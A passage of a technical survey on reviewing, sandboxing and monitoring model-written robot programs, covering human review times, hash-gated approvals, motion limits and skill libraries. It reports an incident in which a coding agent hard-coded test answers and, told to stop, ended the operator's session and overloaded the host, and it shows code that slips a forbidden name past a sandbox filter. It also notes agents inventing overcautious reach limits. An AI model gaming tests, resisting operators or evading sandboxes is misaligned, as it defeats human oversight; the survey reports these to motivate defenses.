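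Both systems rebuilt the scene where the robot would work, so programs from a generic simulator may lose more on the real robot. Tests away from the robot can also mislead. For a robot that inserts an endoscope, replaying recorded data had seemed to support one controller, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop. Simulation is still useful for finding bad programs, such as one that releases an object at the wrong height, before they damage anything. Builders who need a success rate for the real robot have to measure it on that robot, and the 30-run calculation applies again.

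### What readable code adds to a test

Everything described so far also works for an end-to-end policy. A tester can vary the scenes, hold some back, count successes and use the same judges. The audits of benchmark tests mostly rescored VLAs. The number of runs needed for a given confidence is also the same, because the calculation does not depend on what is inside the system.

When a robot program fails, its execution trace can help locate the code to change. In one of ASPIRE's failed runs, the robot could not plan a route to its target. The trace showed which call had failed and that the target lay within about 20 centimetres of a table edge, where collision avoidance rejected it. The agent changed the approach routine to try several angles and ran it again. A VLA has no equivalent code to edit, so developers usually have to collect more examples and retrain it, which can change its behaviour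 in scenes where it used to succeed.

Named calls seem to make feedback more useful. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 revised programs for five simulated tasks using different reports of the same kind of run. It reached 52% on held-back cases when the report followed the program's skills, such as grasping or placing, 36% when it listed each robot motion, and 25% when it covered the whole episode at once. A specific diagnosis does not always help, though. In another study, a small model that received a fixed template of advice repaired 85% of failures, and advice meant for a different failure worked just as well. This shows that some repairs succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, but not that traces are useless, because the templates contained no trace.

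After a repair, the case that revealed the fault has become part of development, and the next score needs new cases.

Testers can also find out which branches of a program a test never ran, which they can't do with a policy's weights. Suppose a stacking program contains a recovery routine for missed grasps, and the gripper misses in 2% of runs. The chance that the routine never runs in 30 tests is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, so all 30 could succeed even if the routine is broken. If the trace shows that the routine never ran, the tester can make the simulated gripper miss on purpose and see what the robot does.

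## Human review of robot programs

A person reading a program can find a fault in a recovery routine that no test has run. But careful reading takes minutes, and many robots finish a task in less than two minutes. Human review therefore suits frozen programs, where one reading covers every later run, much better than programs that a model rewrites while the robot works. There is little evidence on how many faults people catch, and it gives little reason to rely on review alone.

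### What a reviewer has to decide

A reviewer should first check whether the program does what the user wanted, then work out which calls can cause harm, what happens when a call fails, and what must be true of the scene for the program to work. This order saves time because if the program stacks the wrong cube, the reviewer doesn't need to study how it handles failures.

The twelve-line stacking program picks up the red cube and releases it at the right height above the green one, as requested. But it ends with the open fingers still on either side of the red cube. If the next program starts with a sideways movement, the arm will knock the stack over.

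Eight of the twelve lines move the arm or the gripper. The riskiest are the two descents, which push down on whatever is underneath, and the final `open_gripper()`. The measuring calls can't hurt anyone until the arm acts on their results.

What happens after a failure depends on how `move_to` reports it. Suppose the planner finds no way to lower the red cube the last 15 centimetres. If `move_to` raises an error, the program stops with the cube in the gripper. If it returns `False`, the program ignores the value, goes on to the next line and drops the cube from that height. The program's text doesn't show which of these will happen, so the reviewer has to look up the function. For a `move_to` that returns true or false, the reviewer could ask for this ending:

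```python
if move_to(gx, gy, target_z, g_yaw):
    open_gripper()
    move_to(gx, gy, target_z + 0.15, g_yaw)    # clear of the stack
else:
    stop("Could not lower the red cube.")      # keeps hold of it
```

The program also works only if nothing is already on top of the green cube. With 4-centimetre cubes on the table, the underside of the red cube is 15 centimetres up when the arm starts moving sideways, so the robot could hit a taller bottle between the cubes unless the planner avoids it. A person at the table can check both conditions at a glance, so the reviewer should record them with the approval.

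These answers depend on accurate descriptions of the functions, as the misleading description of CaP-X's `plan_grasp` showed. CaP-X's function for calculating joint angles has a similar problem, an undocumented offset of 10 centimetres. *WorldSketch* (2026) reports a rerun of CaP-X's agent on 150 simulated episodes. When the model had one attempt per episode, its program added a similar offset of its own in all 150. Running a program in simulation can expose such a fault quickly, which is a good reason to do so before asking a person to read the code.

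### Minutes to read, seconds to run

If a careful reviewer covers 200 to 400 lines an hour, a 60-line program takes 9 to 18 minutes to review. Fu and colleagues timed Gemini 3 Pro as it wrote and ran code for the cube-stacking task. The average trial took 13 seconds when the model had exact object positions and one attempt, and 114 seconds when it could retry with a written description of what had changed. Even a reviewer ten times as fast would need one to two minutes, about as long as the average trial with retries.

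Harder tasks take longer but can also involve more code. In the *WorldSketch* rerun, the agent could write up to eleven programs per episode, and in 48 of the 150 episodes it used all eleven and failed. If each program had 60 lines, a reviewer would need 100 to 200 minutes to review one of those episodes.

Faster models leave even less time for human review. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a small model with four billion parameters that controls a simulated arm. Its successful episodes take a median of 24 seconds of estimated robot time. Each request to the model takes 1.2 seconds on average, including the movement that follows.

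### Frozen programs and programs rewritten during a task

In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 developed the frozen programs mentioned earlier, which succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on two real arms. It could request demonstrations, in which a person guided the arms by hand, and test changes in simulation. People reset the scene for its development trials at most ten times per task. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times. Successes ranged from 25 for packing bread to 30 for plugging in a charger.

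The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop. At the assumed reading rate, even a 600-line program would take 1.5 to 3 hours to review. The review would remain valid until somebody changed the program, its functions or the setup.

Reading the code might not have caught the project's worst failure. Another version of the charger program, refined only in simulation, failed every real trial because it could not grasp the plug. The researchers attribute the failure to the simulated camera, which measured depth at close range, where the real camera has blind spots. Code that relies on such measurements looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the real camera's limits.

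In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 writes a short function that controls a simulated arm for 50 steps, then receives new camera images and the robot's state and writes the next function. This happens about ten times per episode. The researchers tried each of 57 tasks once. The robot completed 20 tasks (35.1%) with repeated rewriting, compared with 2 (3.5%) when GPT-5.5 wrote a single function for the whole episode.

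Much of the gain seems to come from recovering after a missed grasp. In a larger set of 75 episodes, the robot missed at least one grasp in 55 and later lifted the object in 15 of those. In one episode, the model wrote in its code that the fingers had closed before the hand was low enough, and its new function moved the hand lower.

The model takes a median of 19 seconds to write a reply. The median reply is about 350 tokens, or perhaps 35 lines, which would take a person five to ten minutes to read. A reviewer who had to approve replies as fast as the model writes them would be approving code without understanding it.

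The 3.5% is for untested first drafts, so the results do not show that a robot needs live rewriting to perform well. A builder who can do practice runs can move the rewriting into development, as in *ACE-CaP-0*, and have a person review the result. *RHO* matched CaP-Agent0's accuracy this way. Its frozen programs make no calls to a code-writing model during a run, while CaP-Agent0 makes up to 66 language-model calls per trial.

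The fixed set of tools from Ge and colleagues is a compromise. Because the researchers froze the tools before the test, a reviewer can read them in advance and would then have to judge only single calls, such as "pick up this block and place it there". People can work with calls of this size. A person operating the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated episodes, compared with 15 of 25 for the best model. Approving a model's choices under time pressure may still be harder than making one's own.

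### How well people catch faults

*A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) observed that users often have to check robot programs themselves, even when software generated them. Few studies measure how well people do this. The most useful one comes from industry: *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers who program ABB industrial robots and have 7 to 14 years of experience. The engineers worked on realistic tasks on two days, eight weeks apart, with and without a coding agent that used an open model from 2025.

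In one task, the engineers had 30 minutes to find and fix eight faults that their team lead had planted in a program. Six were logic errors, such as a wrong step in the robot's workflow. Over both days, engineers working without the agent fixed 19 of 24 logic errors, and those working with it fixed 5 of 18. Without the agent, each search took 13 to 26 minutes. On the first day, nobody found all six logic errors. The sample is small and the code was not written by a model, but the results suggest that even experts who know a program contains faults miss some of them.

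Across all tasks, the engineers finished 4 of 21 in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. This result measures productivity, but one of its causes also affects review. The engineers used the agent for every change, even adding a comma, and it repeatedly regenerated large parts of the code. In long conversations, it drifted away from nearly correct solutions. Regenerated code has to be reviewed again, so a reviewer needs to see exactly which lines have changed.

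Newer agents might do better, partly because this one could not see the simulated robot. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a connection to ABB's simulator that lets a model run a program, read the error log and inspect where objects end up.

People also disagree when they only watch the robot. In *GenSim* (2023), an early system for creating simulated training tasks, the three users mentioned earlier accepted between 41% and 80% of the same generated tasks. They judged videos rather than code and spent an average of 13, 5 and 17 seconds on each task. Watching is also the main way people can review an end-to-end policy.

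Experience with robots seems to help reviewers. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), 33 volunteers created plans for a robot, and those more familiar with robots tended to produce better ones. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the volunteers were writing plans rather than checking a model's work.

Code that passes its tests may still need human review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, warns that model-written tests often look adequate but find fewer faults than tests written by people. It also concludes that AI is better at finding possible bugs than at confirming which ones are real. A model can therefore point a reviewer to suspicious lines, but a person still has to check each one.

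### Previews and corrections in plain language

People who can't read code can review a plan in another form. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model's plan for a two-armed robot as a row of steps. Users can open a step to see and change the gripper positions, and can play the plan one step at a time in a physics simulator before the real robot moves.

Thirty-five people tried three versions of the interface on kitchen tasks. One version hid the plan, another showed only its main steps, and the full version let users inspect and edit the details. People felt more in control with the full version than with the hidden plan, and found the system easier to understand. Showing only the main steps made no significant difference to either. The full version also took more effort to use than the main-steps version, and the robot was no more successful with it, so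 a reviewer's feeling of control is not evidence that they have caught the faults. All three versions included the simulator preview, so the study doesn't measure how much the preview helps.

A preview shows what happens in one scene. For the stacking program, it would show the fingers still around the red cube at the end, but it would show the danger to a tall bottle only if somebody had put one in the simulated scene.

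Users can also correct a program without reading it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which a person watches the real robot fail and then says what to change, for example "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". Claude Opus 4.6 uses this advice and the execution trace to rewrite the program.

After up to five rounds of expert corrections, the programs succeeded in 65 of 80 real trials across eight tasks. When a vision-language model gave the corrections instead, the programs succeeded in 30. People noticed problems that are hard to see in camera images, such as a gripper that released an object too far above a surface. But these corrections come after a failure, so they can't prevent the first accident. Each correction also produces new code that nobody has read.

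### Approval tied to the exact text

An approval is worth little if the program can change afterwards. A harness can prevent this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file gives a different hash:

```python
def fingerprint():
    files = program_file + function_files + limits_file    # as bytes
    return sha256(files).hexdigest()

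approved.add(fingerprint())            # when a person approves

if fingerprint() not in approved:      # before every run
    stop("Nobody has reviewed this version.")
```

The fingerprint includes the functions and limits because a new version of `move_to` can make an unchanged program dangerous. It should also cover the weights of any neural network the program calls.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built a similar gate for a physics laboratory, where an agent writes scripts that control equipment for trapping ions. Every call to the equipment needs a permit that is valid only for that call's exact contents. Software issues a permit if the script stays within preset limits in a simulation. A person must approve sensitive operations and can allow an approved call to run several times.

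The system stores a fingerprint of each script that has passed, so an identical script can skip the simulation. If somebody later tightens the limits, the stored approvals remain valid until an operator cancels them. Including the limits in the fingerprint would cancel the approvals automatically, but the laboratory doesn't do this because repeating every simulation after each change would take too long.

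The automatic part of this gate would be hard to transfer to robots. The simulated light detector always returns zero, so the simulation follows only one branch of any script that reacts to a measurement. The guarantee therefore covers only scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements, and every target in the stacking program depends on a measured position.

Approving only the exact text of a program works if the program doesn't change, but it would halt a system like VLCP about ten times per episode. The builder would then have to either make the robot wait several minutes for each review or let unreviewed code run within automatic limits.

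## Limiting what a running program can do

Something outside the code has to limit the harm a robot's program can do, even when someone has reviewed the program, because a reviewer can't foresee every camera error. A software *sandbox* protects the computer by restricting which files, programs and networks the code can reach, but protecting a person standing next to the arm requires limits on the robot's position, speed and force. These motion limits also work on a VLA's output, but a program makes it easier to tie a limit to a particular object or step.

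### Protecting the computer

Before running a program, the harness in Code as Policies rejected imports, special names that begin with two underscores, such as `__class__`, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. This prevents many accidents, but a program can get around it:

```python
name = "_" * 2 + "class" + "_" * 2    # becomes __class__ when it runs
kind = getattr(gripper, name)

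open("calibration.json", "w")         # empties the file
```

The first two lines assemble a forbidden name from harmless pieces. Starting from an object's class, a program can often reach functions that control the operating system. The last line can use `open` directly because the ban does not cover it.

Banning more words would not solve the problem, because the program runs in the same Python process as the code that is supposed to restrict it. The two share memory and permissions, and every library the program is allowed to use is another possible way around the restrictions. A word filter also can't stop a loop that fills up the computer's memory.

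The operating system can enforce stronger limits from outside the program. With *process isolation*, the harness runs the program in a separate process or container that can read only the files it needs and has fixed limits on memory and processor time. Network rules block every connection except the one to the service that runs the robot functions. That service has a permission list, which might allow only `get_pose` and `move_to`.

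An incident reported in *RHO* shows why a builder should not rely on instructions instead of technical limits. In a preliminary run, a coding agent was writing fixed solutions for individual test cases. After being told to stop, it ended the operator's remote login session and started so many processes that it overloaded the host computer. This was one run with a simulated robot, so it does not show how often agents behave this way. The researchers concluded that instructions in ordinary language cannot contain such an agent. In the final system, the agent's workspace contains neither the evaluator's code nor the test data, a proxy forwards only approved calls, and a check rejects any program if the agent that wrote it has changed protected files.

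Other harnesses give the agent even less access. According to *RoboHarness* (2026), the agent that controls the robot in the TinyAstral system can't use a terminal, access files or run code. It can only make fixed tool calls. This removes most of the risk to the computer, but it leaves no program to audit.

### Protecting people and objects

Every sandbox for a robot program must let movement commands through. The call `move_to(0.6, 0, 0.02, 0)` is legitimate code, but it is dangerous if somebody's hand is at that point on the table. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation in which researchers stopped their tests on a real robot after a frontier model's unsafe movements damaged hardware.

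The model cannot be relied on to refuse harmful instructions. In a simulated comparison that Li and colleagues describe, seven frontier models together refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when users made the request in text, but only 25% when the models had to write a program.

The limits therefore belong below the program, in the robot's controller, where generated code cannot change them. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a permitted region, and a force limit stops it when it presses too hard. A speed limit makes both more effective, because a fast arm needs more room to stop. Suppose the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v, the arm travels another

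0.1v + v²/4

metres. That is 35 centimetres at 1 metre per second, but only 4 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second. The controller has to start braking at least that far from the edge of the permitted region.

*RegenHarness* (2026) describes a useful rule for combining these layers. The planner may add restrictions but cannot remove any that a lower safety layer imposes. If safety-critical information is missing, the harness refuses the action.

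In another study that Li and colleagues cite, a system called DroneServer enforced a *geofence*, a boundary that a drone may not cross. The researchers ran 110 simulated trials designed to make the drone leave the permitted zone. The language model declined 48 of the commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the zone. Reporting only the final result would make the model look much safer than it was.

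The international standard ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition covers the robot in one part and the complete installation in another. It states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also incorporates guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. An ordinary Python check in the harness cannot replace a safety function that meets the standard, because the check may stop working when the computer or a sensor fails.

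### When the code stops in mid-motion

A sandbox can create a hazard when it ends a program that has exceeded its time limit, because the arm may keep moving. A controller that has already received a complete path may follow it to the end. If the program was sending a stream of speeds, the controller may keep using the last speed it received.

A *watchdog* prevents this. It is a timer in the controller that stops the arm when messages from the program cease:

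```python
# repeated many times a second in the controller
if now() - last_message_time > 0.1:
    brake_and_hold()
```

A sensible default is usually for the arm to brake smoothly, hold its position and keep the gripper closed, because opening the gripper would drop the object. But if the arm has pinned somebody's hand against the table, holding the position keeps the hand trapped. The builder therefore has to choose a response that suits the task and give people a way to free themselves.

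An emergency stop must work independently of the program and the computer running it. It removes power from the motors, either immediately or after controlled braking, and mechanical brakes then hold the joints. The builder should check whether the gripper stays closed without power.

After a stop, the recovery routine should first check what the gripper holds and measure the scene again, rather than restart the old program. If the arm had stopped while carrying the red cube, restarting the stacking program would drop the cube.

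### Monitors written as code

A speed limit can apply to every task, but whether a pan may tilt depends on what is in it. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, had GPT-4o write rules of this kind as short programs that run alongside the robot's controller. For each step of a task, the model lists conditions that must hold, such as keeping the pan level. Vision software then tracks a few points on the relevant objects, and the model writes a function in this style:

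```python
def pan_is_level(a, b, c):            # three tracked points on the pan
    normal = np.cross(b - a, c - a)
    tilt = np.degrees(np.arccos(abs(normal[2]) / np.linalg.norm(normal)))
    return tilt <= 15, f"The pan is tilted by {tilt:.0f} degrees."
```

The function runs repeatedly without further calls to the model. If it returns `False`, the robot halts and the model uses the message to make a new plan.

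Zhou and colleagues compared these monitors with a system that repeatedly asks a vision-language model whether something has gone wrong. In a simulated stacking task, the robot had a 30% chance of dropping its block at each step. It succeeded in 88.3% of trials with code monitors, 76.7% with repeated questions and 21.7% with neither. With random placement errors of up to 3 centimetres, the success rates fell to 63.3%, 40.0% and 15.0%. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so chance could explain the gap between the two kinds of monitor without placement errors, but probably not the gap with them.

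A current vision-language model would probably do better than GPT-4o at judging images. Code is still faster, and a reader can check the 15-degree limit. But as with ReKep's teapot, the code does not show whether the points are in the right place. In a test with a book, success fell from 65% to 40% when the system used only one camera view.

The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), by StellarEdge AI, describes a harness that compares each movement with its plan. Every movement passes through one gateway, whether the model requests it directly or in a program:

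1. The gateway plans the whole sequence. If it cannot plan one part, nothing moves.
2. It draws the path on a camera image and estimates the duration and clearances.
3. If the model accepts this preview, the robot follows the planned path.
4. After each movement, the gateway compares the gripper's measured position with the planned one. By default, an error of more than 10 millimetres or 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) stops the robot.
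5. The model receives the measured error and a new image, and decides how to continue.

If something blocked the stacking program's last descent 3 centimetres too high, the robot would stop before it opened the gripper.

With GPT-6 Astra, Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 simulated episodes, compared with 22.5% for the same model in the benchmark's reference harness. The gateway explains only part of this difference, because Auriga also has better tools for measuring positions. Both figures measure completed tasks, not avoided collisions.

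The gateway has several gaps as a safety device. It checks the position only at the end of a movement, so the arm can press against somebody until then. The model sets the tolerances, can skip the preview and can ignore a clearance warning. The simulator pauses while the model processes the preview, but with a real robot a person could step into the path during that time. Auriga would still need speed and force limits in the controller.

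Ge and colleagues' tools offer a similar preview, a dry run that returns the plan without moving the arm. If a tool rejects the plan, it reports which stage failed and why. The planning model includes the robot and the table but not the other objects, so a dry run could miss a collision with a bottle.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that stops the robot unnecessarily wastes time, and people may eventually switch the monitor off. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false alarms are acceptable if every alarm makes the robot reset and start again. They used two VLAs in simulation and weighted each reset as heavily as ten normal successful attempts.

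In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by reaching the time limit. Over 1,000 attempts, a detector that stopped all 137 failures immediately would save the time of about 31 resets, or 0.23 resets per failure. Each false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task it would have completed. About 25 false alarms (31 / 1.24) would therefore cancel the saving, which is 2.9% of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded. This limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3% across both VLAs and different timings of the false alarms.

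Real monitors miss some failures and detect others late, so their acceptable rate of false alarms is even lower. For a monitor that checked for a lack of progress, the acceptable rate in this test was 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful simulated runs for a newer monitor, and in 19% to 37% under changing conditions that made failures common.

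These limits apply only when a failure wastes nothing but time. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and the detector prevented it, the same calculation would allow false alarms in roughly 14% of good attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that a short recovery routine, which pauses the arm and backs it away, reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13 compared with a full reset. Even then, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the two main tests. When the only risk is lost time, a builder should therefore have uncertain alarms trigger a quick response, such as a second look, rather than a full reset.

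### Motion limits on a VLA

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) need limits on position, speed and force as much as programs do. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs for violations such as pressing with more than 200 newtons, pushing an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of tabletop runs, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In a kitchen benchmark, policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs.

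These figures show that a high success rate is weak evidence that a robot moves carefully. They do not estimate the risk of injury, because the scenes contained no people and some of the violations, such as nudging a box by 6 millimetres, would be harmless in practice.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that changes a VLA's commands to avoid an obstacle. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and other software measures its position and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. If h is the distance between them, every command must satisfy

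dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that grows with distance. With α(h) = 2h per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but only 2 centimetres per second at a distance of 1 centimetre. It slows down as it gets closer and never touches the obstacle. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, AEGIS chooses the one closest to the VLA's original command.

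The mathematical guarantee covers only the gripper, so the elbow could still hit something. It also assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters like this one with slower checks, in which a vision-language model monitors the robot about once a second.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, took a different approach with a coding agent. The language model proposes a route, and software outside the model rejects it if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The model then proposes another. When an obstacle stands next to the target, the harness also chooses a safer side from which to grasp or place the object. The table shows the results on the same simulated benchmark, which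 counts an obstacle as disturbed if it moves more than 1 millimetre:

| System | Obstacle undisturbed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Coding agent without obstacle checks | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| SafeHarness | 91.9% | 81.2% |

The improvement from 17.1% to 68.9% shows that motion limits can also be effective for a VLA, which doesn't control the robot through a written program. Without obstacle checks, the coding agent did much worse than the filtered VLA, even though the agent was instructed in its prompt not to touch the obstacle.

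SafeHarness has an advantage over AEGIS because it can choose a different route or grasp, while AEGIS can only adjust the next command. Route planning accounts for most of the improvement, and with it alone the coding agent left the obstacle undisturbed in 80.0% of episodes. But a conventional planner could also propose the routes, and SafeHarness uses a VLA for the last 3 centimetres before contact. In 40 trials on a real arm, with GPT-5.5 as the language model, SafeHarness left the obstacles undisturbed 82.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the unprotected agent and 17.5% for π0.5.

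### Limits tied to objects and steps

A program can make a limit apply only while it makes sense. Fan and colleagues had to switch off their tilt rule for tasks that put a bottle in a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt to fit. Their benchmark applies each rule to a whole episode, so it also ignores tilting while the robot carries the bottle to the rack. A program can separate the two steps:

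```python
with limits(max_tilt=15):                # degrees
    carry("wine bottle", to="rack")
insert("wine bottle", into="rack")       # may tilt the bottle
```

A reader can see where the rule begins and ends. Similarly, a harness could limit the arm to 0.1 metres per second after a call to `grasp("knife")`.

A system without a program can also use names, as AEGIS does for obstacles. But in a program, the call that names the object also starts the movement, whereas a policy's caption of its current step does not control the movement.

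Li and colleagues describe LEASH, a system that uses this kind of information. A separate model reviews the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pouring movement before it happens. On 92 simulated tasks, LEASH reduced the rate of harm from 11.2% to zero with GPT-6 Astra as planner and from 61.2% to 12.7% with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The Luna result shows that such a review can still miss many harmful actions.

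A generated program can also leave out the tilt limit or set it too high. The builder can avoid this by putting the limit inside the reviewed `carry` function, so that every program uses it. A detector may still mistake a knife for a spoon, and the harness would then not apply the knife's speed limit. The controller's general limits on speed and force would still apply, because they do not depend on recognizing the object.

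## Maintaining a growing library of model-written skills

A tilt limit inside a reviewed `carry` function protects every program that calls it, but a fault in the function affects them all too. This risk grows when agents store their own functions and repair notes in a *skill library*, because later programs then depend on code that a model wrote and a judge accepted. Such libraries help most when a model already succeeds some of the time. They also preserve mistakes, and changing a shared skill can invalidate the approval of every program that uses it.

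### From a successful run to a stored skill

A library grows as an agent solves tasks. When a judge accepts a result, the harness stores the routine that produced it, along with a description. When a later task seems to match the description, the harness offers the routine to the agent, which can call it in a new program.

Li and colleagues trace skill libraries in robotics to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and stored each skill as a JavaScript function once GPT-4 judged the task successful. Without this check, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. For CaP-Agent0, Fu and colleagues had models distil general-purpose functions from successful robot programs. The agent uses these functions on any task, but it doesn't add what it learns on one task to the library for use on the next.

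ASPIRE does add to its library, mostly in the form of repair notes. One of them came from the failed run described earlier, in which the robot's target lay too close to a table. A shortened note in ASPIRE's style would be:

```
Problem:   the route planner fails repeatedly near a table
Use when:  the target lies inside the table's safety margin
Repair:    try other approach directions, then look for the object again
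Source:    radio task, practice layouts 26-35
```

Before a note enters the library, a second agent has to solve the original task using only that note. A coordinating agent then checks that the repair uses only permitted functions. This is stricter than storing whatever worked once, but success on the original task doesn't show that the advice suits other tasks.

### How much the library helps

Lu and colleagues removed parts of ASPIRE to see what each contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 14% on LIBERO-PRO when it wrote programs from examples and could not test them. It averaged 62% with the execution engine and the skill library, and 72% with a search over many candidate programs as well. Because the test added the engine and the library together, it doesn't show how much of the 48-point gain came from the library.

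Other runs suggest that the library may contribute little to success on short tasks. On ten tasks with moved objects, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 90.6% of trials without notes from other tasks and in 97.0% with them. The stronger Opus 5.5 succeeded in 99.2% without the notes and in 97.0% with them.

A better test used longer tasks and allowed no debugging. Lu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the notes from 0, 25, 50 or 90 source tasks and had it write one program for each of 20 new tasks. Average success rose from 4.7% to 13.7%, 21.5% and 30.5% as the library grew, but success on some tasks fell. On one task that involved a stove, it fell from 68% to 26% when the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90.

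An irrelevant note may have misled the model on the stove task. But each of those percentages comes from 50 runs of a single program, so the model may have written a worse program the second time by chance. In a separate test, three independent ASPIRE runs produced drawer-opening programs that succeeded in 0%, 100% and 0% of trials. The steady rise in the average is therefore much stronger evidence than the fall on one task.

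Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, compared five models with and without a library on five groups of simulated tasks, in most cases with three runs per condition. The gain depended on how well a model did without the library:

| Success without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 percentage points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 percentage points |

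Strong models had little left to gain, and weak ones rarely reused the skills they had saved. Weak models can benefit far more from skills others have prepared. In the benchmark described earlier, these skills greatly helped a weaker model, but restricting the strongest model to them made it succeed less often. A builder should therefore let a strong model write its own code when no stored skill fits.

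The contents of the library also matter. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of trials without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Its own library was mostly recipes for locating objects, with few checks on grasps. Wang and colleagues inspected failures and found that the model reused thresholds and offsets from earlier tasks and kept adjusting these values after they had failed in a new scene.

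### How faults enter and stay

Suppose 60% of candidate skills work, and the judge accepts 90% of the working ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 candidates, the library gains 54 working skills and 8 faulty ones, so the faulty share is

8 / (54 + 8) ≈ 13%.

If faults are independent, a program that calls five of these skills has about a 50% chance (0.87⁵) of avoiding every faulty one. Five is a realistic number, since finished programs in SEAR imported a median of five skills from Opus 5's libraries for the hardest tasks, which held 306 to 322 skills.

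A second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the faulty share to about 3% and the risk for a five-skill program to 15%. It would also reject another tenth of the working skills. Running the same judge twice may help much less, because a judge that misses a certain kind of fault will probably miss it again.

The false success test mentioned earlier, which was wrong 91% of the time, came from SEAR and shows how such a fault persists. The agent calibrated the test on episodes that included only three failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The agent therefore had no example of an object that had moved but ended up in the wrong place.

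A reported success also ended the attempt, so in 637 episodes the robot stopped without trying another grasp. Every later session reused the stored verdict. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores often differ widely between identical runs, so the faulty test may not explain the whole gap.

Stored rules can also be too cautious. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful trials on a real two-armed robot. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent chose itself, typically after a single incident during practice. For example, one agent limited the arm's reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres, and the robot failed in both test scenes beyond the agent's limit. A reviewer who finds `MAX_REACH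 = 0.49` in a program can't tell whether it is the arm's actual limit or a value set after one bad attempt unless the library records where it came from.

### Changing a shared function

Suppose somebody changes `get_pose` to return the top of an object instead of its centre, because this suits a program that picks up plates. Nobody has edited the cube-stacking program, but it now sends the fingertips to the red cube's upper edge, where they may close on air. Any program that calls the stacking program inherits the problem. A harness can find all of these programs by following the calls:

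```python
calls = {
    "grasp":      {"get_pose"},
    "stack":      {"get_pose", "grasp"},
    "tidy_shelf": {"stack"},
    "go_home":    set(),
}

def affected_by(changed):
    found = {changed}
    while True:
        more = {s for s in calls if calls[s] & found} - found
        if not more:
            return found
        found |= more
```

For `get_pose`, this returns `get_pose`, `grasp`, `stack` and `tidy_shelf`, so the approval of `go_home` remains valid. Nobody can draw up such a list for an end-to-end policy, because retraining may change how the robot behaves in any task.

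In SEAR, an agent wrote a skill for pinching the rim of a bowl that was wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. Testing each program 30 times after a change to the skill would take 1,980 runs. That is feasible in simulation, but at two minutes per run it would take a real robot 66 hours.

Contracts can reduce this work. If the new version of a function still meets its stated conditions, earlier static proofs about its callers remain valid. The builder should still test some callers, because a program may depend on something the contract omits, such as where the arm stops.

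Notes are harder to trace than functions. An agent that follows one of ASPIRE's notes writes the repair into its own program, which contains no call to the note. If somebody later corrects the note, programs already written from it keep the faulty repair. The harness therefore has to record which notes the agent read while writing each program.

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) uses the links between skills to guide repairs to skills for Minecraft and a simpler survival game. After a failure, a language model works down from the failed skill through the skills it called, and edits only skills that ran. Repairs involving more than one skill covered 2.7 skills on average with the stronger of two models and 5.0 with the weaker. A reviewer who reads only the failed skill would miss the rest of such a repair.

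The system edits a skill less often as its record improves. The probability that it applies a proposed edit is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−5(0.6 − V))),

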